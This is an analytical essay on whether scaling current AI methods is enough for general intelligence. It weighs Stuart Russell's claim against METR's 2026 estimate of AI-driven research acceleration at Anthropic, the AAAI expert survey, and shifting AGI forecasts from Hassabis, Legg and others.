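AI companies have another answer to Russell. Even if current systems need a new idea to gain an important ability they lack, AI could help researchers find that idea sooner. Agents can write code, run experiments and analyse the results, and the improved models this research produces can then help with the next round.

If this happened, Russell would still have been right that the field needed a new idea. His claim that nobody can schedule such ideas would be weaker, because a company might be able to speed up the search by spending more. The size of the speedup would depend on what limits the search. If researchers already have a list of promising ideas that includes the right one, testing twice as many per year would cut a ten-year search to five years. If the right idea isn't on anyone's list, faster testing would only show sooner that the list is inadequate,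 unless AI can also add to it.

At OpenAI, people still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae, researchers who worked on pretraining attributed every core idea they named in GPT-6 Astra to a person, and said models helped carry the ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change.

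Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. These accounts rely on memory, and it's often hard to tell who had an idea during a conversation, but they are some evidence that an AI system has contributed ideas to a leading AI model. AI systems less often chose what to work on. Help Net Security reports that high-level planning made up little of what agents did at OpenAI between January and August. Researchers still think they are better than agents at picking promising ideas, although one had "no confidence" that this would last.

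Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad instruction under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by the time people would need to do them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A system could lead a large share of research by this measure without having an original idea, because implementation takes so many hours.

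### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR tried to find out how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic as a whole. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers examined internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. They published their assessment on 5 November.

They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

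METR estimated that about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress came from the use of AI, according to Infobae (2026), but stressed that this number was very uncertain. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, the estimate implies that without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

METR's estimate was higher than the acceleration of 1.7 times given in the technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5, because it included newer, unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because they came from informal polls and one person's gain in speed doesn't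 translate directly into faster progress for the company.

An earlier analysis by METR (2026) shows why the two can differ so much. METR considered what it would mean if Anthropic's researchers produced eight times as much code as before. One possibility is that AI had made coding at least 23 times faster, and researchers spent much of the saved time on other work. Coding would then take only 8/23, or about a third, of the time it used to. Researchers who once spent half their working time on code would now spend 17%, and could do about 1.7 times as much of everything else. If a new model needs code and other work in fairly fixed proportions, research would be not much more than 1.7 times as fast.

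The same eightfold rise could come from a smaller gain in coding speed if extra code is very valuable. For example, AI might make coding five times faster while researchers go from spending 50% of their time on it to 80%. We can't tell from the amount of code which of these happened, so it is a poor measure of how much faster research is going.

METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. A shortage of ideas should eventually slow algorithmic progress, so this finding matters for the argument about missing ideas. But METR said it wasn't confident in this assessment, since its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Twelve months is also short compared with the wait Russell had in mind.

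Outsiders can't check most of this. METR got access on the condition that Anthropic could remove non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also wrote that, according to METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

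Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they would for an ordinary study. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, which counts in METR's favour. But Anthropic sells the models whose usefulness METR was assessing and decided which evidence the public could see.

### More AI or more money?

Anthropic's spending also grew during this period, and more money can speed up research even without AI. Naam reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which suggests that a large part of the speed-up came from faster growth in budgets and other resources. The analysis doesn't establish what share AI contributed.

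METR had ruled out one version of this explanation, as it was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. But a company can also spend money on researchers, data and experiments, any of which might improve its models. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which is probably easier than moving ahead, because a company that is behind can copy methods others have shown to work.

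The two explanations also overlap, because AI assistance costs money. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's list prices, and the heaviest tenth used $23,000 or more. An economist could count a similar bill at Anthropic as increased spending, while METR would count the resulting work as a contribution from AI. Both would be right, and they would disagree only about what would have happened if Anthropic had spent the same money on people and experiments.

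A controlled experiment could help to answer that. Anthropic could give comparable teams the same total budget, let some use the latest agents and have the others spend the money in other ways, then compare what they achieved. METR's assessment wasn't such an experiment, so its estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration is an informed judgement.

Even if METR is right about the cause, its measure doesn't show that the ideas Russell called for are getting closer. Anthropic's index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and METR warned that the index may overstate the real improvement. A company could double its progress on such tasks by making many small improvements to known methods. That would help its agents with work people can specify clearly, but the agents might be no better at choosing useful goals in an unfamiliar project or at learning from one project to the next.

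## What experts have judged and predicted

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the best-known survey on whether scaling is enough, with a report by 24 experienced researchers, including Russell. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is close to Russell's general-purpose AI (quoted in O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

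The panel's list of weaknesses also resembled his. According to The Decoder, the panel found that current systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and lacked the structured memory of past events that people have.

### The question and the people who answered it

AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, about a fifth of them students, and let them skip topics. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% is based on between 150 and 260 people. For 150 people picked at random, the margin of error would be about seven points either way. But respondents chose whether to answer, and the margin doesn't cover the bias this can cause.

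Where respondents worked may also have affected the result. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in company research. For example, if 60% of the company researchers and 80% of everyone else doubted scaling, the overall figure would be 76%. At the same rates, a sample with 81% company researchers would give 64%, still a majority.

Among respondents who answered the reasoning questions, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, an older approach that uses explicit logic and rules. Anyone who believes this will probably doubt that larger neural networks are enough.

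The survey's wording doesn't show how strong the doubts were. If every respondent had given scaling a 40% chance of success, they could all have answered "unlikely", and the survey would have shown unanimous doubt. The wording also combines two doubts that Sarma and colleagues treat separately. Larger models may stop improving, or they may keep improving without ever becoming generally intelligent.

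Some press reports changed the question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with "large language models". Someone who expected reinforcement learning in simulated worlds to produce AGI could agree with the Live Science version but disagree with the original.

The meaning of "current" has changed as well. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when companies were just beginning to use reinforcement learning to teach language models long chains of reasoning. Even if the models of 2026 turned out to be nearly sufficient, a respondent could still say that the approaches of 2024 were insufficient.

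The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is much larger and came out a year later, but it doesn't update the result. They collected answers in June and July 2024 and asked mainly about risks and benefits. They invited 99,516 researchers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited.

They criticise surveys that ask researchers for predictions, because such surveys treat respondents as having special access to the future and hide how uncertain and divided the respondents are. They describe the AAAI survey as different because in it scientists reflect on their own field. But its question about scaling also calls for a prediction, so the same criticism applies.

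### Researchers with companies to build

Several prominent researchers think scaling isn't enough, and some have founded companies based on that view. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He argued that the scale is now so large that the field is back to research, "just with big computers". According to Transformer, he also agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, a young company that would benefit if good ideas mattered more than the largest budget.

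Before he left Meta in 2025, Yann LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by ..." His reason is that language models lack a good model of cause and effect, which his start-up, AMI Labs, is trying to build. Richard Sutton, who has a lab called Oak Lab, objects that language models don't learn from their own experience.

People at Anthropic have been more optimistic about present methods. In August 2025 Dario Amodei said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Anthropic gains if customers and investors believe its models will soon be able to learn continually. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI also expected scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free".

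Google DeepMind has invested heavily in scaling, but its researchers leave the question open. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a summary of an essay by Tim Genewein, current models are limited in continual learning, world models, decision-making and creating new concepts. Researchers disagree on whether improving existing designs will remove these limits. Genewein and colleagues also describe a possible "abstraction barrier", where a model that learned human concepts in pretraining might be unable to form new ones from raw data. If so, the human text that gives a model useful larger actions could also make it worse at inventing new ones.

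Nearly all of these people have a financial interest in the position they defend, but they often held the position before they had the interest. LeCun spent decades promoting designs like the ones AMI Labs is pursuing. In September 2026, Russell made a similar argument about warnings of AI risk in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. He denied that the warnings are meant to raise share prices, partly because Sam Altman was already giving them in 2015, before OpenAI existed.

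That is a good reply to the charge of insincerity. But even a sincere founder can find it hard to change his mind after raising money on an idea, so it would be especially informative if LeCun concluded that scaling was enough or Amodei concluded that it wasn't.

### Forecasts that moved closer in 2026

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, changed his forecast for AGI several times within a year. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) compares two of his statements, and *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports a third.

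| When Hassabis spoke | His forecast | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years away | 2031 to 2036 |
| Around the end of May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years away | 2028 to 2029 |

The middle of his range moved more than four years closer in nine months. He credited some of his confidence to progress with agents. He also acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments and the public take the technology seriously, so his public dates may not be purely forecasts.

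Hassabis still thought important abilities were missing. In April he named continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved problems, and said AI also had to become more consistent. In January his standard for AGI included inventing a new theory of physics, and he said systems of the time were "nowhere near" that. Marcus agreed with what Hassabis said in January and predicted that AGI won't arrive this decade.

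According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test". Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is close to what Russell means by the cumulative use of knowledge. A pass would be very strong evidence, but a failure would be harder to interpret because there is far less text from before 1911 than a modern model needs.

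DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had kept roughly the same date for almost two decades. In December 2025 he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, as reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which could also produce new scientific theories, three to six years later.

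Legg would accept a system as minimal AGI if it passed a broad set of such tasks and teams of people then searched for months without finding a weakness. According to VentureBeat, he moved his timeline forward on 25 November 2026, five days after the release of the Riemann proof.

Others changed their forecasts after METR's report on Anthropic. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had expected an AI capable of taking over AI research to arrive in about 2030. Lifland moved his median to 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had put the chance of trends accelerating as they did at only about 4%. The group's new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

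Because these revisions rely heavily on one report, they add little independent evidence to it. If the report overestimates how much AI speeds up research, several forecasts are wrong for the same reason. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought the revisions were overdue, because much of the evidence had been available for months and people had failed to respond to it.

### Russell's predicted return to logic

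In the 2022 essay, Russell thought it likely that within a decade AI would move away from end-to-end deep learning, in which one network learns every step from raw data to output. He expected it to be replaced by systems made of separate parts that represent knowledge in logic and probability. He thought deep learning would still be crucial for connecting these systems to raw images and sound. He noted that many of his colleagues disagreed.

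He gave six reasons. Deep learning needed too much data and often failed in new situations, which might contribute to the failure of major projects such as self-driving cars. People can analyse a modular system more rigorously because they can see what it knows. Networks are a clumsy way to express general knowledge. A learner needs prior knowledge to generalise from a few examples. It's much easier to improve a system by giving it a fact than by giving it thousands of examples.

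The forecast runs until 2032, but the leading systems haven't moved in that direction yet. They are still large neural networks, and they have improved far more than Russell's first reason would suggest. Self-driving cars haven't failed either, but this is weak evidence against him because he cited Waymo's cars as an example of the modular approach.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits Russell's forecast better, because its library consists of separate theorems with exact meanings. Russell had also written that such modular knowledge could be learned from data instead of built by hand. But he expected logic to do the reasoning while networks handled perception. In the Riemann project, the network did much of the reasoning and a logical program checked it.

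Russell has remained critical of scaling. He told New Scientist in 2025 that the vast investment in it seemed misplaced, TechSpot reports. But his remarks in a November 2026 interview could be used to argue for scaling. According to ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, he said that his textbook's 2020 edition had already covered all the basics of large language models, and that if he and his co-author updated it, they would first write that the models had grown.

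The textbook's example was GPT-2, which wrote grammatical paragraphs that nobody expected to be true. If growth in scale explains most of the difference between GPT-2 and the models of 2026, scaling has achieved a great deal. Russell could reply that better harnesses and reinforcement learning on reasoning were new ideas. If so, the field found some of its missing ideas within a few years, mostly by combining existing methods.

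On 24 November he told NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* that AI systems were "already better mathematicians than all the math professors". This overstates the evidence, since people still chose the problem and the starting argument for the Riemann proof. He can still claim that AI systems lack some abilities, because mathematics can be checked unusually exactly. But it would be hard to hold both views without explaining how a system that can't build on its knowledge does better mathematics than people who can.

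### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

Douglas's prediction is hard to score because he didn't define "satisfying". If it means that a released model keeps updating its weights as it works, nothing public by late November suggested that he was right. If it means learning from experience in any form, he was partly right. In 2026, models began to improve with practice at an unfamiliar board game, and the best of them learned the rules of new puzzle games in fewer actions than most people needed.

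A reasonable standard would be an agent that learns a job over several months about as well as a new employee does. Nobody had published such a result, so Douglas's prediction looks too optimistic, although progress was faster than many sceptics expected. He could have avoided the ambiguity by naming a test, such as a fixed set of workplace tasks on which an agent must improve as fast as a person does.

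The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI specialists, found in 2026 that its median expert was probably underestimating progress. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that test scores will rise slowly. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI needs new ideas, because either larger models or better methods could have made scores rise faster than expected.

A forecaster's record depends on which part of a forecast people check, because the same forecast can look too fast in one part and too slow in another. Naam calculates that *AI 2027* greatly overestimated the length of real tasks that AI would be able to finish. But according to Lifland, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic puts AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario.

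### A correct date doesn't identify the method

A forecast of when AGI will arrive combines two possibilities, that scaling is enough and that the field needs a new idea. The chance of AGI by 2029 is

P = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the probability that scaling is enough, a is the probability of AGI by 2029 if scaling is enough, and b is the probability of AGI by 2029 if a new idea is necessary.

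Suppose an optimist about scaling sets s at 80%, a at 60% and b at 10%. The optimist's chance of AGI by 2029 is then 0.48 + 0.02, or 50%. A sceptic sets s at 20% and agrees that a is 60%, but sets b at 47.5% because they think researchers are close to the missing idea. The sceptic's total is 0.12 + 0.38, which is also 50%.

If AGI then arrived in 2028, the optimist and the sceptic would have forecast it equally well. Knowing only the date, the optimist should be 96% confident that scaling had been enough (0.48/0.50), and the sceptic 24% confident (0.12/0.50). They would still disagree about Russell's claim that scaling won't supply the missing abilities.

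Hassabis's statements resemble the sceptic's position, since he names missing abilities and still gives an early date. Patel similarly expects superintelligence by 2030 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), while repeating that models lack basic learning abilities. Short forecasts like these conflict more directly with Russell's view that nobody can schedule a breakthrough. Russell's view would look weaker if the missing ideas arrived within the two or three years Hassabis expects, though one success could still be luck.

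Predictions about particular abilities are more useful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he also predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop.

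Many of those games take dozens of hours and have their own rules, so success would be good evidence of both long-term planning and learning, especially on games released after the model's training. To tell whether success had required a new idea, outsiders would also need to know what the developer had changed since 2026.
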